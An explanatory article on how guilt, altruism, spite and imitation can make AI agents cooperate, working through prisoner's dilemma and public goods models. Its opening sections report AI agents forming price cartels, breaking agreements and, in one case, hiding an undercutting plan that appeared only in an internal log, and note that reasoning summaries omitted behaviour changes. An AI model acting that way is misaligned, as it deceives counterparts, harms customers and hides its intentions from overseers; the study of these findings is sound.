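# Guilt, imitation and spite as ways to make AI agents cooperate

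## Why would an AI agent need a reason to cooperate?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. When two agents serve owners with different interests, each may do best for its own owner by not cooperating, even though both owners are worse off if neither agent cooperates. Economists and biologists call this a social dilemma. Researchers have adapted several designs for AI agents from studies of how people and animals escape such dilemmas. A designer can give an agent a penalty, which researchers call guilt, when it gains at another's expense. The designer can also make the agent copy how others behave, or make it willing to harm those who don't cooperate, out of spite or as a deterrent.

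### A price war between vending machines

In July 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, published a simulation in which three models ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could email one another, and all three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight and that Opus then matched the lower price. The three models made more deals, of which Opus broke eleven, Sol two and Kimi one.

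An example with two of the sellers shows why the agreement was fragile. Suppose customers buy 100 bottles a day, always choose the cheaper machine, and split evenly when prices are equal. If both sellers charge $2.15, each sells 50 bottles at a margin of 65 cents and earns $32.50. If one drops to $2.14, it sells all 100 bottles and earns $64, while the other earns nothing. If both drop, each earns $32. Each seller earns more by dropping its price, whatever the other does, but when both drop, each earns 50 cents less than if they had kept the agreement. That loss is small, but the same reasoning applies at $2.14, then at $2.13, and so on down towards $1.50, where the profit runs out.

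The episode is weaker evidence about profit-seeking agents in general than it seems. According to Сизов, the task was to earn more than the other models, so an agent benefited from a rival's losses as well as from its own sales. The models also knew that they were in a simulation. Customers had good reason to welcome the betrayal, because sellers who cooperate on price form a cartel. Andon Labs' later *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Cooperation can harm third parties, so a designer may well want an agent that declines it.

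AI agents already trade goods on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, closing 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees to approve any of them. That market was friendly because both sides gain from any deal they accept, unlike in a price war. Agents will also face harder cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists financial traders and social media bots among the agents that now interact strategically for different users, and warns that developers do not currently train language-model agents to deal with competitors or adversaries. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together well when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they meet as long-lived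 peers with their own goals.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the two-seller problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A player who defects on a cooperator receives T, two cooperators receive R each, two defectors receive P each, and a player who cooperates with a defector receives S, where T > R > P > S. The running example uses T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

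| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers are material payoffs: what each agent receives from the game itself, before any term for guilt, altruism or spite.

A best reply is the move that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best reply to either move, so A does not need to predict what B will do. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves in which each is a best reply to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. The players therefore earn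 2 points in total, when they could have earned 6 by cooperating.

A reason to cooperate has to outweigh what an agent gains by defecting. Suppose A thinks B will cooperate with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns A an average of 3*p* points, and defecting earns 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, which is 1 + *p* more. Defecting therefore gains A 1 point if B is certain to defect and 2 points if B is certain to cooperate, so the temptation is greatest with the partners A would most want to keep.

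Some reasons to cooperate come from outside the agent. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues (2025), in *Collective cooperative intelligence*, distinguish outside authorities, which use taxes, subsidies or penalties to make selfish actions less attractive, from arrangements in which peers respond to defection themselves. When peers meet repeatedly, an agent with purely selfish goals may cooperate today because a partner will otherwise retaliate tomorrow. But Barfuss and colleagues point out that reciprocity is hard to stabilise among many, mostly anonymous participants, and that no single authority has enough power to enforce cooperation on global problems such as the climate. The vending-machine agents had weak versions of both safeguards and still broke their agreements. They faced each other for a simulated year, and they could complain to a "management" address, which always replied that it might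 or might not act and never did.

With more than two players, researchers usually use the public goods game. Each player receives some points and decides how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among everyone, including those who gave nothing. With four players, 10 points each and a multiplier of 1.6, every point in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. If all four give everything, each ends with 16. If one gives nothing and the rest give everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 10. It is harder to harm only the free rider here than in a two-player game, because withholding a contribution hurts the whole group.

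### What a designer can fix

A designer can change what the agent values, the rule by which it acts, or the process that trains or selects it.

A preference specification describes what an agent values, written as a utility or reward function. It can include guilt, which makes gains at another's expense count for less, though the agent still chooses whatever it values most. It can also include altruism, or spite in the strict sense of valuing another's loss for its own sake, at least under some conditions. Guilt makes the agent that has it less inclined to defect, whereas spite towards defectors gives the other player a reason not to defect.

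A rule of action specifies what an agent does without specifying what it wants. One such rule is "Do what your partner did last time", which Barfuss and colleagues note has done well against far more complicated strategies. Another is "Harm whoever defected in the last round". An agent can follow this rule without spite, as instrumental punishment, if it harms a defector to change later behaviour and would stop if the harm had no effect.

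In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce behaviour found in demonstrations or text. "Imitation" can therefore mean that an agent learned from other people's behaviour during training, or that it copies its current partner move by move. Guilt can also be ambiguous. A designer who subtracts a guilt term from the reward changes the training process, but whether the finished agent values anything resembling that term is an empirical question.

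Agents built in any of these ways may cooperate in one game but behave differently when the conditions change. Suppose the partner can no longer find out who defected. An agent with a large enough guilt term still cooperates, because the term penalises defection whether or not anyone discovers it. An agent that cooperated only to avoid punishment now defects. An agent that copies its partner's last move keeps cooperating as long as its partner does. If the demonstrations used to train a system show what people did when nobody was watching, the system will probably do the same. Otherwise, its behaviour is hard to predict.

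### Inferring motives from behaviour

Watching an agent cooperate therefore reveals little about why it does so. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, give the example of an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. The agent may care about the group for its own sake, or it may help only because copies share its goals. The two motives look the same while the copies' interests align, but only an agent that cares about the group should keep cooperating when the copy's reward is opposed to its own.

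Perrault and Wilder suggest creating situations in which the motives predict different choices. An experimenter can vary whether the partner will learn of the decision. If cooperation rises when the partner will find out, the agent is partly motivated by reputation or the hope of a returned favour. The experimenter can also use rewards that are of little use for later favours, such as the chance to do a preferred kind of task. An agent that gives up such a reward for its partner in a single encounter is probably not seeking a later return. Another test is to describe the partner differently without changing its practical usefulness. A change in the agent's behaviour then suggests concern for the partner itself, but unchanged behaviour is uninformative. The experimenter can instead change how useful the partner is. In that case, unchanged behaviour counts against a self-interested explanation,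 while a change could have either cause. Each inference depends on an assumption about what the manipulation affects, so Perrault and Wilder recommend combining several.

They tried this on three models in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits a round for upkeep, and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It chose between packages that paid different amounts to itself and another model. One measure was the model's altruism weight, which is the number of credits for itself that it treated as equal to one credit for the other model. A weight of 1 means that it values the two equally.

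When the partner had similar goals, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 both had a weight of about 1, so those choices alone would not distinguish their dispositions. Sol's weight fell when the partner was simply a different model, and rose again when future partners would be able to see its choices. Fable treated nearly every partner as well as it treated itself, and publicity made little difference. Perrault and Wilder conclude that Sol's cooperation with models unlike itself is mainly instrumental and that Fable's is mostly not. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, was closer to Sol. It showed some concern for others in every condition and was more generous in public.

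The wording of the prompts mattered greatly. Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 credits to a partner introduced as its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork", although the prompt defined both as an instance with the same weights and context. Perrault and Wilder take this as a sign of concern for others that depends on felt closeness. But if Sol treats a continuation as its own future, the sacrifice is ordinary self-interest. They also warn that current models do not have very stable dispositions in this area and that a change of framing can alter behaviour dramatically. Instructions do not always have such a large effect. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for higher asking prices. In the sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), the choice of model again made more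 difference than the instructions. These findings are compatible with Sol's behaviour because the markets measured bargaining skill more than willingness to cooperate.

Reading an agent's reasoning sometimes helps. In the vending simulation, Opus emailed Sol an offer to end the price war, but its plan to keep undercutting Sol on the most profitable items appeared only in its internal log. With other models, the text is less informative. Perrault and Wilder found that several of Sol's clearest changes in behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.

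### Five tests for a design

Motives are hard to observe, so a fair comparison of designs has to be based on how the agents behave across a range of partners and conditions. Five tests cover most of what a designer would want to know.

- **Cooperation achieved:** how often agents of this design cooperate, with one another and with other kinds of agent.
- **Exploitability:** how much a selfish partner can gain at the agent's expense.
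- **Payoff destroyed:** how much the agents lose by harming one another. An agent that pays 1 point to take 3 from a defector destroys 4.
- **Knowledge required:** what the agent must know about others, such as their past moves, their payoffs or their intentions.
- **Stability:** whether the design survives when more successful agents multiply, or when the agent itself goes on learning.

The simplest possible design, an agent that always cooperates, shows how these conflict. Two such agents earn 3 each, destroy nothing and need to know nothing about each other. But a selfish partner takes 5 and leaves the agent with 0. The design does even worse on stability. If a share *x* of a population always cooperates, the rest always defect and pairs meet at random, a cooperator averages 3*x* and a defector 1 + 4*x*. Defectors earn 1 + *x* more whatever the mix, so if higher earners multiply, the cooperators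 die out. Further training can have the same effect on a single agent. Barfuss and colleagues explain that the equations biologists use for competing types in a population also describe one learner shifting between actions. The share of each type in the population corresponds to the probability of each action. A learner rewarded only with its material payoff, and facing partners whose behaviour does not depend on its own, will therefore drift towards defection.

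## How do guilt, altruism and spite change a prisoner's dilemma?

An agent that values only its material payoff defects in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever it expects its partner to do. A designer can change the agent's preferences by adding a term for how the partner fares. The material payoffs stay the same, but the agent ranks the outcomes differently, and cooperating may become its best reply. Suppose two such agents meet once, choose simultaneously and know the payoffs of the running example (T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0). Some proposed terms make an agent cooperate only if it expects its partner to cooperate, while others make it cooperate even when it expects its partner to exploit it by defecting.

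### Altruism

*Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) defines an altruist's utility as its own payoff plus *a* times its partner's, where *a* is the altruism weight. A selfish agent has *a* = 0.

Cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff and raises its partner's, so the agent cooperates if the partner's gain, multiplied by *a*, is at least as large as its own loss. If the partner defects, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating (it gets 0 instead of 1) and the partner gains 4 (5 instead of 1), so cooperating is a best reply when *a* is at least 1/4. If the partner cooperates, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating (3 instead of 5) and the partner gains 3 (3 instead of 0), so *a* has to be at least 2/3.

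An agent therefore needs less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. With a weight between 1/4 and 2/3, it cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, which is the reverse of reciprocity. This is because the altruism term depends on how much the partner stands to gain, not on how the partner behaves. If both agents have a weight of 0.5, their utilities are as follows, with A's first.

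| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2.5, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 2.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is an equilibrium. An agent can raise its utility from 4.5 to 5 by defecting when the other cooperates, and from 1.5 to 2.5 by cooperating when the other defects. If the agents don't randomise, the only equilibria are the two in which one defects and the other cooperates, for material payoffs of 5 and 0. There is also an equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.6 material points on average, less than the 3 each would earn if both always cooperated.

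A selfish partner always defects, so it scores 5 points against any agent with a weight above 1/4, and that agent scores 0. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 makes an agent exploitable without making it cooperate with a partner that is sure to cooperate. Above 2/3, the agent cooperates with everyone, but a selfish partner can exploit it just as easily. Alger and Weibull show that moderate altruism can also do harm in repeated play, because an agent that would rather give in than retaliate cannot credibly threaten retaliation.

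The weight of about 1 that Perrault and Wilder measured for Claude Fable 5.1 would be well above 2/3 if it carried over to this game. People seem to care much less about strangers. In Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), *Inferring Hidden Motives*, participants chose between two allocations of points to themselves and another player, with payoffs that varied at random between 1 and 5. Most participants put some value on the other player's payoff, but they valued their own about nine times as much. That is roughly *a* = 0.11, too little to make anyone cooperate in the running example. The comparison is loose because the study's fitted function also has terms for inequality and is not linear in the payoffs. But it suggests that if people cooperate with strangers in a game like this, plain altruism is probably not the main reason.

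### Guilt and envy

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function that depends on who is ahead. For two players, it is

*U* = own payoff − α × max(partner's payoff − own payoff, 0) − β × max(own payoff − partner's payoff, 0).

The weight α applies when the agent is behind and β when it is ahead. Economists often call these terms envy and guilt. At β = 0.5, an agent that is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this implausible, so they assume β is below 1. They also assume people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so α is at least as large as β.

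Two agents that make the same move get equal payoffs, so neither term applies. An agent that defects on a cooperator is 5 points ahead and has a utility of 5 − 5β. Cooperating gives it 3, so cooperation is the best reply to a cooperator if β is at least 0.4. An agent that cooperates with a defector is 5 points behind and has a utility of −5α, whereas defecting would give it 1. Defection therefore remains the best reply to a defector, however large β is. With β = 0.6 and no envy, the utilities are:

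| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma has become a coordination game, in which each agent wants to match the other's move. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and both agents prefer mutual cooperation.

Guilt makes an agent act like an altruist, but only when the agent is ahead. Its utility is then (1 − β) times its own payoff plus β times its partner's, which is equivalent to altruism with a weight of β/(1 − β). At β = 0.4 that weight is 2/3, exactly the altruism needed to cooperate with a cooperator. When the partner is ahead, the agent no longer cares about the partner's payoff or, if it also feels envy, wants to reduce it. A guilty agent therefore does not knowingly cooperate with a defector, while an equally generous altruist does.

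The guilt needed for cooperation also depends on the payoffs. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini in which people played a prisoner's dilemma once with T=7, P=2 and S=1. As the experimenters raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4, 5 and 6, the cooperation rate rose from 23% to 34%, 51% and 60%. Over the same range, the guilt weight needed to cooperate with someone who is sure to cooperate falls from 0.67 to 0.17, so the result fits the guilt model. The altruism weight needed also falls, so the result fits altruism too and doesn't show which motive people had.

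In a larger group, a single defector can undo the effect of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt extend their function by averaging the gaps between the agent and each of the other players. In the four-player public goods game, every point in the pot returns 0.4 to each player. If an agent holds back a point while the other three contribute everything, it gains 0.6 and its lead over each of them grows by 1, so it contributes if β is at least 0.6. If one of the three gives nothing, holding back a point increases the agent's lead over only two players and also narrows the free rider's lead over the agent. The agent then contributes only if β is at least 0.9 + α/2, which is impossible if α is at least as large as β and β is below 1. Fehr and Schmidt show that, under certain conditions, one selfish player can cause everyone else to contribute nothing, even if the others care a lot about fairness.

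An altruist in the same group who contributed a point would lose 0.6 and give the others 1.2 in total. It would contribute whatever the others did if *a* was at least 0.5, so altruism is better at sustaining the public good but worse at protecting the contributors.

### Spite

Under linear spite, an agent's utility is its own payoff minus *s* times its partner's, the reverse of altruism, which adds the partner's payoff. Defecting on a cooperator gives the agent 2 more points and the partner 3 fewer, so it raises the spiteful agent's utility by 2 + 3*s*. Defecting on a defector raises it by 1 + 4*s*. Both gains are positive at any level of spite, so in a single game the agent always defects, just as a selfish agent does.

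Spite also reduces what two agents gain from cooperating. Two selfish agents would both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, if they could commit to it. For two spiteful agents, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation raises each one's utility from 1 − *s* to 3 − 3*s*, a gain of 2(1 − *s*), which falls to zero at *s* = 1. Each agent then cares only about the difference between their scores, so no agreement could make both better off. The models in Andon Labs' vending simulation were in a similar position, because their task was to earn more than one another.

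Linear spite also does not deter anyone from defecting here, because a selfish agent whose partner is sure to defect does best by defecting too. To deter its partner, an agent must make the harm it does depend on how the partner behaves, for instance by punishing defection afterwards.

Envy is a conditional kind of spite, because an envious agent values another's loss only while the other is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that a player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the player ahead at least (1 + α)/α dollars, where α is the strength of the envy. That threshold is $1.25 when α = 4 and $3 when α = 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, players can't give up some of their own payoff to reduce the other's, so envy can only make cooperation with a possible defector less attractive.

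Some people may also enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out because they have almost no effect on the equilibria of the experiments they consider. Stanley and colleagues found that antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates suggested.

### What the agent believes about its partner

An agent with a guilt term has to guess whether its partner will cooperate. If it puts the probability at *p*, cooperating has an expected utility of 3*p* − 5α(1 − *p*), and defecting has an expected utility of (5 − 5β)*p* + (1 − *p*). For β above 0.4, cooperating is at least as good when

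*p* ≥ (1 + 5α) / (5α + 5β − 1).

With guilt β = 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), the agent cooperates if it thinks its partner will cooperate with a probability of at least 0.5. Raising α to 0.5 raises this threshold to about 0.78, because the agent now minds being cheated more. Both examples violate Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that envy is at least as strong as guilt. At α = β = 0.6, which satisfies the assumption, the threshold is 0.8. Under this assumption, the threshold stays above 2/3 for every β below 1. Without envy, it can fall almost to 1/4.

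A designer doesn't have to copy human envy, and leaving it out makes cooperation easier in this game. But an agent without envy takes more risks. If it cooperates when it estimates a 50% chance that the other player will cooperate, and the estimate is right, it is exploited half the time.

Stanley and colleagues found that people's own choices showed more guilt than envy, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. But when participants predicted someone else's choices, they initially expected more envy than guilt. If people made the same mistake in a prisoner's dilemma, they would think their partners were less willing to cooperate than they are, and might defect against someone who was ready to cooperate.

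Altruists respond to beliefs in the opposite way. By cooperating, an altruist gives up 1 + *p* points on average and gives its partner 4 − *p*, so it cooperates if its weight *a* is at least (1 + *p*)/(4 − *p*). This threshold rises with *p*. An agent with a weight of 0.5 cooperates only if it puts the probability that its partner will cooperate at 2/3 or less. With a weight of 0.3, the probability must be about 15% or less.

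Hashidate finds that when agents don't know how altruistic their partners are, the outcome depends on whether the temptation to exploit a cooperator, T − R, is larger than the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S. When the loss is larger, an agent needs less altruism to cooperate if it expects its partner to cooperate, so expectations can be self-fulfilling. In an example with T=2, R=1, P=0 and S=−2, and altruism weights spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, agents all cooperate if they expect cooperation and all defect if they expect defection.

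The defecting equilibrium in that example lasts only if nobody expects any cooperation. If the agents expect 10% of their partners to cooperate, the formula implies that about 14% will. If they then expect 14%, even more will cooperate, and so on until everyone does.

The running example is the other type, because the temptation is 2 and the cost is 1. If altruism weights are spread evenly between 1/4 and 2/3 and everyone knows this, there is only one rate, about 54%, at which agents will cooperate if they expect others to cooperate at that rate. Hashidate concludes that agents' beliefs about one another matter more for cooperation than their actual altruism. In the running example, that conclusion fits agents with guilt terms, whose expectations can be self-fulfilling, better than it fits altruists.

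Hashidate also argues that agents need confidence in their beliefs. An agent that doubts its estimate of its partner's altruism guards against error by acting as if the partner were less altruistic, and it adjusts further as its doubt grows. In one example, with T=10, R=5, P=1 and S=0, an agent's best estimate gives a 64% chance that its partner's altruism exceeds a benchmark of 0.43. As the agent's confidence falls, the adjusted chance drops to 57%, then 36%, then about 1%. Hashidate concludes that doubt can prevent cooperation that the original estimate would have supported.

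For altruists in that game, this conclusion conflicts with Hashidate's own formula for best replies. An agent with an altruism weight of 0.5 defects if it thinks its partner has a 64% chance of cooperating, but cooperates if it thinks the chance is 36%. Pessimism should therefore make altruists more willing to cooperate. The argument works for guilt. An agent with β = 0.6 and no envy cooperates on an estimate of 60%, but defects if doubt leads it to act on 45%. Hashidate gives an example with guilt and envy in which doubt has this effect, but it includes guilt weights of up to 3, and the model requires them to be below 1. Hashidate proposes testing the idea on people who are equally altruistic and hold the same belief about their partners, but differ in how confident they are in it.

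### Guilt about letting someone down

A player can feel guilty for disappointing someone even if the player doesn't end up richer than them. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) defines guilt by what the partner expected. An agent lets its partner down if the partner receives less than it expected before play began and the agent could have prevented at least some of the shortfall. The agent's utility is its own payoff minus *g* times the part of the shortfall it could have prevented.

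Suppose that both agents plan to cooperate and expect 3 points each. If A defects, B receives 0, which is 3 points less than B expected. A's utility is 5 − 3*g* if it defects and 3 if it cooperates. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if *g* is at least 2/3 for both agents.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large *g* is. Each agent expects 1 point and receives it, so neither is disappointed, and an agent that cooperated alone would only lose a point. More generally, Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove that in any game with simultaneous moves and no element of chance, every equilibrium in which selfish players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when guilt is added.

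One agent exploiting the other can also be an equilibrium. Suppose B plans to defect and expects A to cooperate, so B expects 5 points. If A defects, B gets only 1, and A has let B down by 4. A therefore cooperates if *g* is at least 1/4. B feels no guilt about defecting, however large its own guilt weight, because A expected to receive nothing. If *g* is at least 2/3 for both agents, all four outcomes are equilibria, and the agents' expectations alone determine which one occurs.

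These results support the objection that an agent can escape guilt by lowering its partner's expectations. If B cooperates but thinks there is only a probability *e* that A will do the same, B expects 3*e* points. A's guilt from defecting is then 3*eg*, and A cooperates only if *eg* is at least 2/3. Guilt therefore gives the least protection to partners who have learned to expect little. For example, an agent with *g* = 1 cooperates with a partner that is 90% sure it will cooperate, but defects on one that is only 50% sure.

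Under Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition, an agent cannot reduce its guilt by changing its partner's expectations after play has started, but it can do so beforehand by making announcements or acquiring a bad reputation. An agent that convincingly announces "I will defect, and I expect you to cooperate" frees itself from guilt and, if its partner has a guilt weight of at least 1/4, may pressure the partner into cooperating.

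A designer could remove this loophole by fixing the standard in advance. For example, guilt could apply when the agent leaves a cooperator with less than 3 points, whatever the cooperator expected, but not when the partner defects. The game would then become the same kind of coordination game that Fehr and Schmidt's guilt term creates.

Taking turns also helps guilt produce cooperation. Suppose A moves first and everyone expects mutual defection, so A expects 1 point. If A unexpectedly cooperates and B defects, A gets 0 and B has let it down by 1. B therefore prefers to cooperate if its guilt weight is above 2. Since A can foresee this, A cooperates, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. Battigalli and Dufwenberg give a different sequential game in which guilt rules out the selfish outcome in the same way.

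Because guilt depends on the partner's expectations, promises can help produce cooperation. In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) proposed guilt aversion as a reason why communication may produce cooperation even in a game played once. If a promise raises the partner's confidence from 50% to 90%, the guilt from defecting rises from 1.5 to 2.7 points for an agent with *g* = 1. Defecting on a cooperator gains only 2 points, so the promise is enough to change the agent's choice.

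Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe guilt from blame, which depends on how far the partner thinks the agent meant to let it down. With two players who move simultaneously and don't randomise, the two kinds of guilt produce the same equilibria. With more players, the equilibria can differ. In one example, Ann and Bob can each steal $2 from Cleo, who sees only that her money has gone. If Ann steals, Cleo may not know whether to blame her or Bob, so at least one of them has less reason to abstain under guilt from blame. Abstaining is an equilibrium under ordinary guilt for any weight on guilt above 1, but under guilt from blame the weight must be at least 2. An agent motivated by guilt from blame may therefore behave worse when its partner cannot tell who defected.

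### Homo moralis

An agent can also consider what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Alger and Weibull call an agent that gives this some weight *homo moralis*. Its utility is (1 − *k*) times its actual payoff plus *k* times the payoff it would have received if its partner had made the same move. The weight *k* runs from 0, for a selfish agent, to 1, for an agent that considers only the payoff it would get if both made the same move.

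Against a cooperator, *homo moralis* has a utility of 3 if it cooperates. If it defects, it receives 5 but would have received 1 if both had defected, so its utility is 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*. Cooperation is therefore the best reply if *k* is at least 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating has a utility of 3*k* and defecting has a utility of 1, so the threshold is 1/3. As with altruism, there is a middle range, here between 1/3 and 1/2, in which the agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. A selfish partner can get 5 points by defecting against any agent with *k* above 1/3.

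These thresholds assume that the agent either cooperates or defects, without randomising. An earlier draft by Alger and Weibull adds the condition that R + P exceeds T + S. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because R + P is 4 and T + S is 5. When the condition fails, *homo moralis* may prefer to randomise. With *k* = 1/2, its best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate half the time. If the agent can randomise, it cooperates fully with a cooperator only if *k* is at least 2/3, and with a defector only if *k* is at least 1/2.

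*Homo moralis* and an altruist may make the same choice for different reasons. Alger and Weibull explain that an altruist considers the harm it does by defecting, whereas *homo moralis* considers what it would lose if both defected. If a cheated cooperator lost 2 points instead of receiving 0, the altruism needed to cooperate with a cooperator would fall from 2/3 to 0.4, because defecting would do more harm. The threshold for *homo moralis* would stay at 1/2.

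The difference also matters in coordination games, where Alger and Weibull find that morality can eliminate inefficient equilibria but altruism cannot. Suppose two agents each get 3 points if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. If the partner chooses Y, an altruist does too, because switching to X would leave both with nothing. *Homo moralis* switches if *k* is above 1/3, because it gives weight to the 3 points each would get if both chose X.

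### What the agent has to know

The preferences differ in how much an agent must know about its partner before it can act on them.

| Preference | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if | Must know about the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | *a* ≥ 2/3 | *a* ≥ 1/4 | Its payoffs, in a common unit |
| Guilt and envy | β ≥ 0.4 | Never | Its payoffs, in a common unit and from a common starting point |
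| Linear spite | Never | Never | Nothing in this game |
| Guilt about letting down | *g* ≥ 2/3, if the partner expects 3 | *g* ≥ 1/4, if the partner expects 5 | Its payoffs and what it expected |
| *Homo moralis*, without randomising | *k* ≥ 1/2 | *k* ≥ 1/3 | Which of its moves count as the same as the agent's |

An agent with Fehr and Schmidt's guilt term also needs to predict its partner's move, whereas an altruist with a weight of at least 2/3 cooperates whatever its partner does. Fehr and Schmidt note that players don't have to be told what others earned if they know how everyone's payoffs depend on their moves. The agent also needs to know whom to compare itself with and what counts as an equal outcome. In a laboratory, Fehr and Schmidt can reasonably assume that participants compare themselves with one another and regard equal payoffs as fair. A designer of trading agents would have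 to decide whether an agent should compare itself with the other agent, that agent's owner or everyone else in the market.

Expectations are harder to observe than payoffs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg assume that players know one another's guilt weights, an assumption they call "clearly farfetched". They also assume that, in equilibrium, players are right about what others expect. An AI agent would usually have to infer its partner's expectations from messages, and the partner could gain by exaggerating them.

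Comparing payoffs between agents is difficult even when both report honestly. In an ordinary game between selfish players, tripling all of B's payoffs doesn't affect how either plays, because B's best replies stay the same and A doesn't care about B's payoffs. But it can change what an altruist does. If A gives B's payoffs a weight of 0.1, A normally defects whatever B does. Tripling B's payoffs has the same effect as raising that weight to 0.3, which makes A cooperate when B defects. A partner could therefore exploit an altruist by overstating its own payoffs.

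Fehr and Schmidt's function also depends on how many points each agent starts with. Suppose B receives an extra 5 points whatever happens. If A defects while B cooperates, both now end with 5 points, so A feels no guilt and defects even if β is close to 1. The extra points would make no difference to an altruist, because they don't affect how much B gains from A's cooperation. They also wouldn't affect guilt about letting B down, if B had expected them.

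*Homo moralis* avoids these comparisons because it considers only its own payoffs. *Quick summaries of two papers on Kant and game theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between doing what is best for oneself if everyone does it and doing what is best for everyone if everyone does it. Only the second requires adding up different agents' utilities, and *homo moralis* uses the first. This still requires a clear definition of doing the same thing. Both players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same two moves, but a buyer and a seller don't, so a designer would have to decide whether a seller hiding a fault in its goods is doing the same thing as a buyer hiding how much it is willing to pay.

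## When do guilt-prone agents survive among agents without guilt?

An agent with a guilt term passes up points that a selfish agent would take. If agents copy whoever scores higher, guilt may therefore die out, just as unconditional cooperation does. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread in this way, to work out which guilty agents survive. When every agent can meet every other, those that feel guilty whatever their partner feels lose out to defectors. Agents that feel guilty only if their partner would too can survive, provided they lose few points by finding out.

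### Guilt as a counter with a threshold

Each agent in the model has a counter that starts at zero and rises by 1 whenever the agent does something it considers wrong, which here means defecting. When the counter reaches the agent's threshold, *G*, the agent can relieve its guilt by apologising or by punishing itself. The model uses self-punishment, which lowers the counter by 1 and takes γ points from the agent each time. Cimpeanu and colleagues consider only two thresholds: an agent with *G* = 0 punishes itself as soon as it defects, and an agent with an infinite *G* never feels guilty.

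This differs in two ways from guilt as a dislike of being ahead. When two agents defect on each other, neither is ahead, but both can feel guilty. Guilt also subtracts γ from the score that other agents use to decide whom to copy, so it puts the agent at a disadvantage as well as changing what it prefers.

The agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. An agent that cooperates loses *c* and gives its partner *b*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are T=2, R=1, P=0 and S=−1.

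Non-social guilt follows any defection, whatever the partner feels. Social guilt follows only if the partner cooperates or would feel guilty about defecting too. It carries an extra cost, γs, because the agent has to observe its partner's guilt or signal its own. The model has six strategies:

- **Cooperator:** always cooperates and feels no guilt.
- **Defector:** always defects and feels no guilt.
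- **Non-social repenter:** defects once, pays γ, and then cooperates whatever its partner does.
- **Social repenter:** does the same if its partner would feel guilty too, but otherwise keeps defecting and doesn't pay γ.
- **Non-social unrepentant agent:** defects in every round and pays γ each time.
- **Social unrepentant agent:** defects in every round and pays γ only if its partner would feel guilty too.

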